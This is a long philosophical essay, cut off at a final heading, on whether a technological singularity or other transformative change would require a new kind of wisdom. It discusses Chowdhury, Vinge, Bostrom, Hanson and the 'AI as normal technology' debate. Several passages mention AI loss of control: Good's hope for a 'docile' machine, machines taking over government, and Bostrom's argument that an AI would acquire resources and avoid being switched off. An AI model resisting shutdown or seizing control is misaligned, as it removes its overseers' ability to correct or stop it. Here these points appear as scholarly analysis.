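# Does Transformative Change, Such as a Technological Singularity, Call for a Distinct Kind of Wisdom?

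## The claim that transformative change needs its own wisdom

Wisdom, as philosophers and psychologists usually describe it, is good judgement about what to do and what matters. People seek it from those who have lived long or thought hard about how lives go. Some writers argue that this judgement draws on the past, which would be a poor guide after a deep enough change, so people living through such a change would need another kind of wisdom. Their extreme case is a technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which technology escapes human prediction or control, usually because machines have become more intelligent than people.

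Debashis Chowdhury (2007) named this other kind of wisdom in *A Transformative Wisdom*, a short web essay with no data and hardly any references. It appeared on The Wisdom Page, a website that Copthorne Macdonald (2011), in *About Us*, says he created in 1995 to put wisdom-related material online. The idea has older and stronger statements, but Chowdhury's essay is a convenient place to start because it touches on nearly every step of the argument in a few pages.

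### The basic terms

Theorists of wisdom agree on little, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), they do agree that a wise person has an unusually good grasp of how to live well. Robert Nozick's long list of what this involves includes understanding the most important goals, how to reach them without too great a sacrifice, the dangers along the way, and the limits nobody can avoid. Stephen Grimm reduced it to three kinds of knowledge: what is good or important for well-being, where one stands in relation to it, and a strategy for getting it. Aristotle's term for practical wisdom is *phronesis*, the developed ability to see what a particular situation requires and to act on it.

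Extrapolation means inferring what will happen, or what will work, from what happened or worked before. A commuter who leaves at seven because the road was clear at seven all last month is extrapolating. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) extrapolated from Moore's law, which he stated as processor speed doubling every eighteen months, to estimate when computers would match the raw power of a human brain. He was willing to rely on the law for about the next fifteen years. Speeds might keep doubling after that, he wrote, but Moore's law would not be a reason to think so. Forecasters would have to consider what is physically feasible and accept more uncertainty about dates.

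Transformative change is change that alters the conditions of human life at least as deeply as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The comparison comes from a definition of "transformative AI" by the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, complains that most readers think of something far too small. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the shift that followed the industrial revolution was much larger than any produced by the Black Death or the two world wars. The comparison is still rough, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, find it far from obvious what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would have to involve.

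Environmental policy uses the phrase "transformative change" differently. In *Planet in Peril* (2024), the intergovernmental biodiversity panel IPBES applies it to system-wide shifts in views, structures and practices that societies ought to bring about on purpose. Chowdhury means a change that arrives whether or not anyone wanted it.

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including "general wisdom". The usual account of how one might arise goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who observed in the 1960s that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine that beat people at all such work could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called this runaway process an "intelligence explosion". In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge took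 superhuman intelligence to be the essence of the singularity, which he described as a point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

### How wisdom grows, and where Chowdhury thinks it stops

Chowdhury starts by distinguishing three kinds of intelligence (intellectual, emotional and spiritual), each strongest at a different stage of life. He admits that his curves for them are subjective, since nobody can reliably measure emotional or spiritual intelligence. None of the three yields wisdom by itself. To be wise, a person has to apply intelligence in a certain order.

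Chowdhury's account begins with learning about the sciences, the arts, social organisation and spiritual belief. This learning slowly develops into what he calls integrative understanding, a grasp of how each subject relates to the others and how things look to people of other cultures, ages and sexes. The last step, which he says people sometimes skip, is an "integrative mental model". Someone who has one can imagine how several people would each react to a course of action, according to their character, and see how it might turn out before anyone tries it.

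Chowdhury says that a wise person can find the best course overall and also list the conflicts it will cause. For example, two brothers might ask an old neighbour whether they should farm their land together. She knows farming, how money and family affect each other, and the two men themselves, so she can picture the first bad harvest and tell them what they will quarrel about.

The neighbour's model rests on what she has seen and heard. Chowdhury lists personal experience, what family and friends pass on, and the lessons of history as sources of such knowledge. "The game changes", he writes, when the emerging reality resembles none of it. Within a century, a trans-human civilisation could be spreading towards the scale of the visible universe, or humanity could have permanently ceased to be a progressive force in its region of the cosmos. His main example is the singularity, and he treats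 the fall of the Inca empire as a historical precedent. He argues that the wisdom people need at such times is "not easy to arrive at" by extrapolating from what used to work. They have to examine what it means to be human and what intelligence is for. Because no single mind can do this, he proposes a "civilizational brain" of people and machines together.

The essay has two weak spots that matter for the larger question. The first is its use of the word "kind". Early on Chowdhury asks for "a special kind of wisdom", but near the end he asks for "a higher degree of wisdom", which is different. His method for the civilizational brain doesn't settle which he means, because it repeats the earlier three steps of learning about everything, connecting it, and building a model to try things out in. The changes are in who does the thinking and how much they take in. The difference may be very large,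 but it isn't obviously one of kind.

The other weak spot is Chowdhury's use of history. He says that the lessons of the past give out, yet he draws on history to say that a population losing its foothold in a new reality has only three options: give up and perhaps die out, retreat to a niche, or enter a symbiosis with the newcomer. He favours symbiosis, partly because simple cells merged about 1.5 billion years ago and opened the way to complex life. This extrapolates from a very distant precedent. He could reasonably reply that broad patterns survive when particular lessons don't, but then we can still learn something about the singularity from the past, and "nothing like the reality we have known" was too strong.

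### Older and stronger statements

In the nineteenth century, Alexis de Tocqueville wrote in *Democracy in America* that he had gone back "from age to age up to the remotest antiquity" without finding a parallel to the social revolution he was watching. He concluded that the past had "ceased to throw its light upon the future", but he added that some of the main features of the new order were already visible, so even he did not think novelty left him with nothing to go on. People have thought their situation unprecedented before, during changes that later generations treated as precedents. That is a reason for caution about such claims, but it does not show that the next one will be wrong. In the twentieth century, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, called for a new ethics on similar grounds, arguing that technology keeps producing situations before which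 "the lessons of experience are powerless".

Vinge gives the strongest version of this claim for the singularity itself, because he offers a reason why human models should fail. He points out that animals adapt and invent, but often no faster than natural selection can test things in the world. Humans can test possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that could run such tests at much higher speeds would be to humans roughly what humans are to other animals.

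Vinge's prediction is uncomfortable for Chowdhury's three-step account because Vinge expects machines to surpass people at the inner trial run, the step that completes wisdom for Chowdhury. Chowdhury says the mental model fails because the facts are new, so a patient person might hope to learn them, but in Vinge's account the facts would keep changing faster than any human could learn them.

Yet Vinge extrapolates too. He expected greater-than-human intelligence some time between 2005 and 2030, largely because computer hardware was steadily improving. He said he had only analogies for what would follow, chiefly the rise of humankind. These positions are consistent, since a trend can give grounds for expecting a break without indicating what comes after it. But anyone who argues for the singularity in this way uses extrapolation to predict that extrapolation will soon fail, and so can't dismiss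 it entirely.

### The argument in six steps

None of these writers sets the reasoning out as a formal argument. Put in order, it runs as follows.

(1) Transformative change makes the future unlike the past in ways that matter to choice.

(2) Extrapolation is then unreliable.

(3) Ordinary wisdom works by extrapolation.

(4) So ordinary wisdom is then unreliable.

(5) Another capacity would do better, and people can attain it.

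(6) That capacity is a distinct kind of wisdom.

Premise (1) is deliberately weaker than Chowdhury's wording, in which the future is "nothing like" the past. It requires only that the future differ in ways that matter to a decision. Many revolutions may change which trade to teach a child but not whether to keep a promise to a dying friend. Premise (2) holds only for the regularities that have broken, and a person can still rely on others.

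The step to (4) is valid if wisdom works wholly by extrapolation, but that is where (3) is doubtful. A transformation seems to threaten Grimm's three pieces of knowledge unequally. People learn strategies for living well from what has worked, so a transformation could quickly ruin them. Knowledge of where one stands is also vulnerable, because the things one judges it by may change. Knowledge of what is good or important looks more secure, at least at first sight. If the three differ in this way, (4) reduces to the claim that parts of ordinary wisdom become unreliable. That is still worth worrying about, but it is much less dramatic, and it leaves the wise person with something to work from.

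Nothing in (1) through (4) supports (5), because an unreliable guide may still be the best one available. Walkers with an old map, for example, should keep it unless somebody has a newer one. Premise (5) also contains two claims, that something would do better and that people can get it in time. A capacity that people gained only after living through several singularities would satisfy the first claim but not the second, since it would come too late to help anyone facing a singularity for the first time.

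The gap before (6) is the easiest to miss. Even if something does outperform ordinary wisdom in a transformation, it could be a body of knowledge, a forecasting technique, an institution, or a habit of moving slowly rather than a new kind of wisdom. When Bostrom stopped trusting Moore's law, he turned to physical feasibility, which probably does work better at long range than extending the curve. Judging feasibility takes physics and engineering. So a person could accept the first five claims, singularity included, and still deny that anyone needs a new kind of wisdom.

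### When is a kind of wisdom distinct?

To judge (6), we need a way to tell a new kind of wisdom from more of the old kind, or from something that isn't wisdom at all. We will use the distinct-kind test: a capacity is a distinct kind of wisdom only if a person who is fully wise in the ordinary sense could still lack it.

A wise judge with thirty years' experience who moved to a country with unfamiliar laws would decide some cases badly if she had to rule on her first morning. She would lack information about the statutes, precedents and local customs. But she would already have the capacity to notice that her old rules may not apply, ask people who know, and hold back from ruling until she has learned enough. A judge who lacked that capacity, and confidently applied the law of her old country, would not have been fully wise at home either. The wise judge's early mistakes therefore give no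 reason to think the locals have a kind of wisdom that she lacks.

Philosophers of wisdom mostly support this verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Sharon Ryan's view that people should not be considered less wise because they had bad luck in what they could know or lacked a modern education. Otherwise, Socrates and Confucius would not count as wise. The same entry describes two people who understand living well equally, one of whom also knows how to open an emergency airway by piercing the neck. It seems odd to call that person wiser. Dennis Whitcomb partly disagrees. He thinks that if two people understand living well equally, the one who knows more about a valuable academic subject is wiser. Even on his view, though, the extra knowledge gives that person more wisdom, not a different kind.

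The airway case also shows why the test says "only if". A fully wise person could lack the surgical skill, but that doesn't make the skill a kind of wisdom. A candidate has to be wisdom as well as something the wise can lack. Aristotle thought Thales and Anaxagoras had philosophical wisdom, a knowledge of remarkable and divine things, but lacked practical wisdom because they didn't know what was to their own advantage. A defender of transformative wisdom likewise has to show that someone could fully possess one kind of wisdom and lack the other. This is hard to establish, since many philosophers would say that even Thales had deep knowledge rather than wisdom.

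Either side can win the argument through its definition of ordinary wisdom. If a critic defines it as good judgement in every possible circumstance, a fully wise person lacks nothing relevant, and (6) is false by definition. If a defender defines it as only what past sages knew how to do, any new competence counts as a new kind of wisdom. Grimm's distinction between being wise as a person and being wise as a mechanic or a botanist would help the defender further, because being wise about singularities could count as another specialty. The fair definition lies between these extremes and treats ordinary wisdom as the judgement about living well that the wisest people have actually had, including whatever ability they had to cope with what was new to them. How much that ability covers is partly a factual question, which a definition can't answer.

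## What makes a change transformative, and what a singularity would be

Premise (1) is that transformative change makes the future unlike the past in ways that matter to our choices. Writers who argue for it tend to combine four features, describing such change as sudden, unprecedented, permanent and out of control. Chowdhury merges the first and last when he describes the singularity as change so fast that nobody can steer or slow it.

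A change's speed is how much happens before people have time to respond, and its novelty is how little it resembles anything they know. A change is irreversible if nobody can undo it without unacceptable expense or harm. It involves a loss of human control if people can no longer steer or stop it, even when they see where it is heading. A change can have any one of these properties without the others.

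Only novelty bears directly on premise (1). Speed matters because experience of the new conditions may come too late to be useful. Irreversibility and loss of control make mistakes more serious, but they don't make the past a less reliable guide. A glacier advancing on a village may be unstoppable, and the houses it crushes are gone for good, but the villagers can measure its progress and leave in time, as their grandparents did.

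### Four changes compared

Electrification was slow. New general-purpose technologies usually take hold slowly because firms have to reorganise before they gain much from them. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam power brought its gains only after 1830, because steam-powered sectors were at first a small part of the economy (reported in IMF 2025). To use electricity, factories had to rebuild their production lines. An owner who had learned to crowd his machines around one central steam-driven shaft had to unlearn this, but he had decades to do so and could watch other owners try first.

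Yet electrification is about as irreversible as anything people have deliberately done. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* points out that removing electricity now would very likely cause catastrophic loss of life by disrupting health care and international trade. People kept control in the everyday sense of choosing where to run the lines and how to regulate them, but nobody chose the overall result.

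The 2020 pandemic was much faster. Governments across the world were closing schools and borders within about three months of the first reports from Wuhan. Although the virus was new, people had dealt with pandemics before. Mediterranean ports had quarantined ships since the fourteenth century, and some cities had closed schools and theatres in 1918. People never fully controlled the spread, though they had vaccines within a year. The deaths were irreversible, but most of the restrictions could be lifted, and within a few years daily life was recognisable again. So a very fast change can be much less transformative than a slow one.

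Chowdhury's own example is the fall of the Inca empire, in which he says Pizarro and about 160 armed Spaniards sent almost ten million people into a "death spiral". This description leaves out most of the causes. When Pizarro seized the ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in November 1532, Atahualpa had only just won a civil war against his half-brother Huáscar. That war began after their father died, probably in an epidemic. Many historians think it was smallpox, which had spread overland ahead of the Spaniards, though others doubt the diagnosis. Peoples the Incas had conquered, including the Cañari and the Huanca, then fought on the Spanish side, and later epidemics killed a large part of the population.

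The Incas were also the only side without a precedent for the conquest. Atahualpa had received reports of the Spaniards and judged them too few to threaten his army. He had no way of hearing about Mexico, where Cortés had taken the Aztec ruler hostage thirteen years earlier. Pizarro did know about it, and he successfully extrapolated from it, using much the same method.

Like the experienced judge on her first morning in a foreign country, Atahualpa lacked information. Perhaps a more cautious ruler would have kept his distance from armed strangers, but that is old advice, not a new kind of wisdom. The Incas also learned quickly. By 1536 the new ruler, Manco Inca, was besieging the Spaniards in Cusco, and some of his fighters had taken up captured weapons and horses. An Inca state survived in the mountains at Vilcabamba until 1572. Chowdhury is right that the old order did not recover, but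 the case mainly supports a bleaker point than his, that a change can be too great for people to survive intact, whatever wisdom is available to them.

A singularity, as Chowdhury and Vinge describe it, would have all four properties. Whether a singularity must have them depends on which of the word's several meanings is intended.

### Three senses of "singularity"

The oldest sense is accelerating change. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. Vinge, who quotes the passage, thinks von Neumann meant normal progress, not machines with superhuman minds. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) popularized this sense. He plotted long-term curves of technological progress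 and argued that change would become so rapid and deep that it would transform human life irreversibly. He also expects superhuman machines, but he starts his argument from the curves.

The second sense is the intelligence explosion, from I. J. Good's 1965 paper. Good's argument requires only a machine good enough at designing machines, not a long historical trend. He called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He therefore saw loss of control as a danger that an intelligence explosion might bring, not as part of its definition. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

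The third sense is Vinge's limit of prediction. He writes that science-fiction writers were among the first to notice it. They could once set their most fantastic civilisations millions of years ahead, but by the 1980s they "felt an opaque wall across the future", and it was getting closer. This sense concerns what observers can know, so it is the one premise (1) relies on.

Vinge distinguishes two ways a machine might exceed people. A "weakly superhuman" mind would think like a person, but much faster. People could perhaps anticipate what it would do by taking longer over the same problem. A "strongly superhuman" mind would differ in kind. Vinge asks whether a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. The barrier to prediction he describes would be much harder to overcome if machines were strongly superhuman, but rapid improvement alone does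 not guarantee that they would be.

### What a growth curve does and doesn't imply

A simple equation shows how far the three senses can come apart. Let I stand for the level of machine intelligence, on some agreed scale, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dI/dt = k·I^r

Here k is a positive constant that sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly the intelligence already reached speeds up the next gain. Dividing both sides by I^r and integrating from a starting level I0 gives, for any r other than 1,

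I^(1−r) = I0^(1−r) + (1−r)·k·t

When r is below 1, I grows more slowly than an exponential. With r at one half, for example, it grows roughly with the square of the time. When r is exactly 1, the solution is the exponential I = I0·e^(kt), which doubles at regular intervals. When r is above 1, the right-hand side of the equation shrinks as time passes, and it reaches zero at

t* = 1/((r−1)·k·I0^(r−1))

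At that moment I is infinite. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense. With a starting level of 1 and k at 0.1 per year, the three cases look like this:

| Years elapsed | r = 1/2 | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

All three columns accelerate, since the yearly gain keeps growing in each, but only one reaches infinity in a finite time. Accelerating change is therefore much weaker evidence for a singularity than it sounds. The columns also differ by less than one per cent at the end of the first year, so a forecaster with slightly noisy data could not tell at that point which one the world was following.

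But that comes from not knowing r. Someone who knew r, k and the starting level could calculate I for every moment before t*. On the steepest curve, for example, they could work out by hand that intelligence is at 100 after 9.9 years. So even acceleration this extreme does not by itself make the future unpredictable.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing the world by t* at the latest, and the infinity should not be read as a forecast. Shortages of energy, materials or time for experiments would slow growth well before then.

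Good's argument does not supply a value for r either. Suppose one machine scores 100, the machine it designs scores 150, and the next scores 175, with each gain half the size of the one before. Every machine designs a better one, forever, but none reaches 200, so the feedback loop leads to a plateau. Vinge allowed for such a plateau. He wrote that if people never managed to automate the design work behind better hardware, performance would level off in what would look like a golden age and also be "an end of progress".

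The equation does not describe what the machines would do with their intelligence. Two worlds could follow the same curve even if machines cured diseases in one and took over the government in the other. Vinge's claim is about what the machines would do, so he needs the further premise that people cannot foresee the choices of minds much better than their own. This premise is somewhat plausible. A chess beginner cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, because if he could, he would be able to play as well as the grandmaster. But he can predict that he will lose. People may likewise be able to make some predictions past Vinge's wall, and these may be among the ones that matter most to choice.

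### Whether AI is such a change

Writers mean different things when they call AI transformative. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* collects four definitions. Holden Karnofsky's, from 2016, compares AI's effects to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe require long-term impacts "as profound as the industrial revolution", while Dafoe alone requires "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". Michael Horowitz's definition covers AI that can go beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, so it describes a system's capabilities rather than its effects on society.

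Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone propose three levels of transformative AI, all involving "practically irreversible" change, meaning change that no motivated group could reverse, whatever its knowledge and resources. Narrowly transformative AI would change one domain in this way, as nuclear weapons changed war. Transformative AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would also shift the measures of human progress and well-being as sharply as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Irreversibility is clearly not enough by itself to make a change transformative, since people are more or less stuck with the QWERTY keyboard, another of the paper's examples, and it hardly transformed anything.

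None of the four definitions or the three levels includes speed or loss of human control. AI could therefore meet even the highest standard over a century, with people in charge throughout, which would be a transformation without a singularity. The reverse is harder to imagine, though Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone raise the possibility that radical change could come without any milder stage as a warning.

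The relevant evidence for an intelligence explosion is whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company did not find a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Both findings can be true, because a laboratory could hand over a quarter of its work to AI and still wait just as long for computers to finish its experiments. The share of work that AI leads matters in the equation only if it affects dI/dt, the rate at which machines improve.

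Some evidence from outside the companies shows what the agents cannot yet do. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Conduct Open-Ended AI Research?*, gave AI agents two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the questions rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, a list of their essays, call this "early evidence", which seems right for two cases. It suggests that judging a result's worth may remain a bottleneck after machines take over the programming. It does not show how long the bottleneck will last, and the share in Anthropic's figures rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months.

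### AI as normal technology

The most developed case against treating AI as a singularity in the making is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe AI today, to predict its foreseeable future, and to advise treating it as a tool that people can and should control. They contrast this view with the picture of AI as something like a separate species.

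They predict that the large economic and social effects will take decades. Narayanan's slides on the essay divide the route from laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own speed limit. First, researchers invent a method, such as a large language model. Companies then turn it into products, which is slow because a model that can do a task is often not reliable enough to be trusted with it. Passing the bar exam, for instance, doesn't show that a model can do a lawyer's job, because lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. Next, individuals learn to use the products. Finally, organisations, laws and norms adapt, as factories had to adapt to electricity.

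Adoption also limits invention, because some systems have to fail in the real world before anyone can improve them. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra explains that this causes delays because developers must wait for the data and people may not want to be guinea pigs in the meantime. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a close reading of the essay, adds the problem of knowledge that firms keep secret or have never written down, such as "how we do things here".

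Narayanan and Kapoor then consider what follows if this is right. They expect people to spend more and more of their working time specifying what AI systems should do and keeping them under control. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. Machines easily beat people at chess because raw computation helps so much, but Narayanan and Kapoor think most tasks are not like chess. They examine the risks of accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend), and recommend resilience, meaning a society's capacity to absorb harm and adapt. They argue that drastic measures to contain a superintelligence would concentrate power and leave society more fragile if AI turned out to be normal.

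The label "normal technology" is disputed. In a 2026 interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Mounk objected to Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still feels "pretty abnormal". Watters (2026) resists the word on different grounds in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk for a series on critical perspectives on AI in education. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) accepts the label more readily, at least for adoption, and finds people taking up generative AI in such an ordinary way that it is "boring even". This is evidence about present systems, but the dispute is mostly about later ones.

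In *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply to early critics that "normal" does not mean predictable. They think technical capabilities are easier to forecast than social effects, which emerge from how people and technology interact. Few observers expected some chatbot users to develop what the press calls "AI psychosis", and the wave of AI election manipulation that many expected has not materialised. As an example, they say Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the coming five years was eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about society.

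Narayanan and Kapoor reject both a sudden takeoff and a loss of human control, but they accept that AI will produce situations nobody foresaw. They compare themselves to people at the start of the industrial revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. So the modest version of premise (1) does not depend on a singularity, and it is true even on the view of the singularity's best-known critics.

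They also argue that self-improving AI would not change their minds, because many of the obstacles to building and using powerful systems lie outside the design that an AI system could improve. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks, because replacing it involves institutional obstacles that a more capable computer would not remove.

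*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. It rejects six of the essay's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits. It also denies that people could manage the risk by controlling systems whose goals they had failed to align with their own.

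Part of the disagreement is about whether the bottlenecks would persist. Reorganising a firm takes skilled people who learn how it works and redesign its routines, and sufficiently advanced AI might do much of that labour. But it would not get a law through a legislature, at least not in any way people would welcome. Narayanan and Kapoor's position is therefore stronger where institutions cause the delay than where a shortage of skill does.

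Their view is also hard to test. They say a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone more sceptical of it, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. That is consistent, but it means better models cannot be evidence against their view until the effects appear. To their credit, they plan to track when AI agents cross the capability thresholds needed for large effects in particular fields, and they accept that this would make their thesis much harder to defend. They also admit that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong.

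The most useful criticism came from the journalist Derek Thompson, who mostly agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan. In May 2026 he praised their essay and accepted its account of slow effects on jobs, but asked what would happen if it was wrong, and worried especially about cyberattacks and biological weapons. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan answered that they had never based their case about misuse on slow adoption. An attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce or wait for a regulator. Their argument about misuse depends on defenders being able to use the same tools at least as well, as happened with earlier software for finding security flaws, and on governments paying to protect hospitals, schools and power grids. They don't expect a smooth transition, and they say attackers may have the advantage for a time.

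AI could therefore be both a fast and a slow change. The same system could take twenty years to alter how hospitals are run and an afternoon to shut one down. A hospital manager could reasonably rely on experience to handle the gradual change but might have almost none that applied to the shutdown.

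## When the past stops being a guide to the future

Nobody could run a hospital or cross a road without extrapolating from the past. Premise (2), that extrapolation becomes unreliable in a transformation, must therefore be narrower than a general claim that the past is an unreliable guide.

A philosophical argument for the general distrust comes from David Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume pointed out that people who expect tomorrow's bread to nourish them, because bread always has, are assuming that the future will resemble the past. Logic can't prove this, since there is no contradiction in supposing that tomorrow's bread will poison them. Experience can't prove it either, because arguing that the future will resemble the past since it has so far assumes the very thing to be proved. Hume thought that people make this assumption out of habit rather than reason,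 and he continued to rely on it himself.

His problem is as serious in ordinary times as during a singularity, so it gives no special reason to distrust experience during a transformation. Premise (2) depends on the claim that particular regularities people have relied on have stopped holding or soon will.

Bertrand Russell's example in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) is closer to what Chowdhury and Vinge have in mind. A man feeds a chicken every day of its life, and the chicken comes to expect food whenever he appears. One day he wrings its neck. Russell wrote that "more refined views as to the uniformity of nature" would have been useful to the chicken.

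The chicken's rule fitted everything it had observed, and another month of feeding would only have made the chicken more confident. Nothing about the farm changed on the last morning. The man had been feeding the chicken in order to eat it, so killing it was part of the same plan. A cleverer chicken could have predicted this from the past by noticing that older chickens were killed once they were fat.

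### Patterns and mechanisms

Russell's chicken expected the farmer to keep feeding it because he had fed it every day before. A cleverer chicken would also have extrapolated, but from the mechanism behind the pattern. It would have asked why the farmer fed it and what else he might do for the same reason, which would have given it a warning, which the first chicken never had, that he might kill it.

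Computer chips are a real example. For decades, engineers who shrank a transistor could also lower its voltage, so chips ran faster without getting much hotter. Around 2005 they could no longer lower the voltage enough, because too much current leaked through the tiny transistors. Clock speeds stalled at a few billion cycles per second, although manufacturers kept fitting more transistors on each chip. Extending the curve of past clock speeds would have produced a badly wrong forecast, but an engineer who knew why speeds had been rising could see what would stop them.

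Knowing the mechanism does not answer Hume, since the belief that the mechanism will keep working also rests on induction. But in practice it helps people work out the conditions under which the pattern should fail, and sometimes lets them predict things that have never happened. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos worried that the explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere. They had no earlier tests to go by, so they calculated how quickly such a reaction would lose energy and concluded correctly that it would die out.

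Reasoning from mechanisms can also fail when it leaves out a mechanism that matters. In 1954, designers from the same laboratory expected a hydrogen bomb, tested as Castle Bravo, to yield about six megatons. It yielded fifteen because one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would contribute almost nothing, turned into more fuel. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

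### Which regularities break

Anyone who claims that the past is no longer a guide should be able to name the regularities that have ended. During the worst month of Germany's hyperinflation in 1923, prices doubled roughly every four days. Savers who trusted the old value of the mark lost nearly everything, and pensions and long-term contracts became worthless. But a loaf still took the same amount of flour, and people still wanted to feed their families, which led them to spend their wages within hours and hold on to goods rather than cash. Someone who reasoned from human motives could have predicted much of this.

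Prices, institutions, motives and physical laws tend to last different lengths of time because they depend on different things. A price can change as soon as buyers and sellers change their minds. An institution usually lasts longer, but only while enough people go along with it. Human motives have changed so little over recorded history that modern readers easily recognise the wounded pride in Homer. The laws of physics, as far as anyone knows, have not changed at all.

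A singularity would be unusual because it could make knowledge of human motives much less useful. This could happen even if people still wanted the same things, as long as machines without human motives made the important decisions. A historian who knows how frightened kings treat their rivals may have little idea what to expect from a ruler that isn't human. This seems to me the best case for premise (2), and it would be a more fundamental change than anything that happened in Germany.

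Even then some regularities would survive. A superintelligence would still need energy, would have to get rid of heat, and could not send a signal faster than light. Bostrom has also argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to acquire resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve that goal. Critics doubt that future machines will pursue goals so single-mindedly. But if Bostrom is right, his prediction would hold even beyond the point where Vinge thought prediction would fail.

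### Adams, Kurzweil, Modis and Hanson

Vinge used a trend in hardware to predict a point beyond which trends would be useless. The American historian Henry Adams had done something similar ninety years earlier. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts that in 1904 Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" for technology, starting from the rate at which coal extraction doubled. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

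He deserves little credit for the date, despite what AI companies were doing in 2025. He got it from the growth of coal mining, and he had no mechanism linking that growth to computers.

Kurzweil's version is more careful. He accepts that any single technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then very fast, then levelling off as it nears some limit. But he argues that a new technology with a steeper curve then takes over, so the series as a whole keeps growing exponentially. The forecaster Theodore Modis, a persistent critic, thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of one large S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curve will take to level off.

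This is hard to settle from the data. Suppose three quantities all start at 1 and initially double about every year. The first has a ceiling of 1,000, the second a ceiling of 100,000, and the third no ceiling. After five years they are about 31, 32 and 32. After fifteen years they are roughly 970, 24,700 and 32,800. By the time an observer can tell them apart, most of the growth that mattered may already have happened.

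Modis's own forecast shows that someone can know growth must end without knowing where. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the adoption of the internet and expected the share of people using it to settle at around 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini put the share in the United States at about 92 per cent and still rising. Modis had called his forecast notional, so it would be unfair to make too much of the error. But an S-curve was the right kind of curve, since the share of users cannot exceed 100 per cent, and he still misjudged the ceiling by a wide margin.

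Kurzweil's cascade has a different weakness. It requires a successor to appear whenever a technology is exhausted. This has happened in computing, where transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. But without some account of why the next successor must arrive, Kurzweil, like the chicken, is assuming that a pattern will continue because it has continued so far.

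The economist Robin Hanson treated the breaks themselves as the data. In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), he fitted estimates of world production over two million years with a few periods of steady growth, each much faster than the one before. The economy of hunters doubled about every 224,000 years, that of farmers about every 909 years, and industry about every 6.3 years. (The last figure is for industry's own mode of growth. The world economy as a whole, which still mixed farming and industry in his model, had not reached it.)

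The economy grew about 246 times faster under farming than under hunting, and about 144 times faster under industry than under farming. If another jump of similar size followed, the economy would double every nine to sixteen days.

Hanson's approach has an advantage over extending a single curve. An observer in 1700 who knew only farming societies would have expected slow growth to continue, while one who also knew how farming had replaced hunting would have had a precedent for a shift to faster growth, though no idea that steam engines were coming. But there were only two such jumps, and the figures for early production are largely guesses about population size. Hanson wrote that the record only "weakly suggests" a new mode within the century.

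### Is it a dispute about history?

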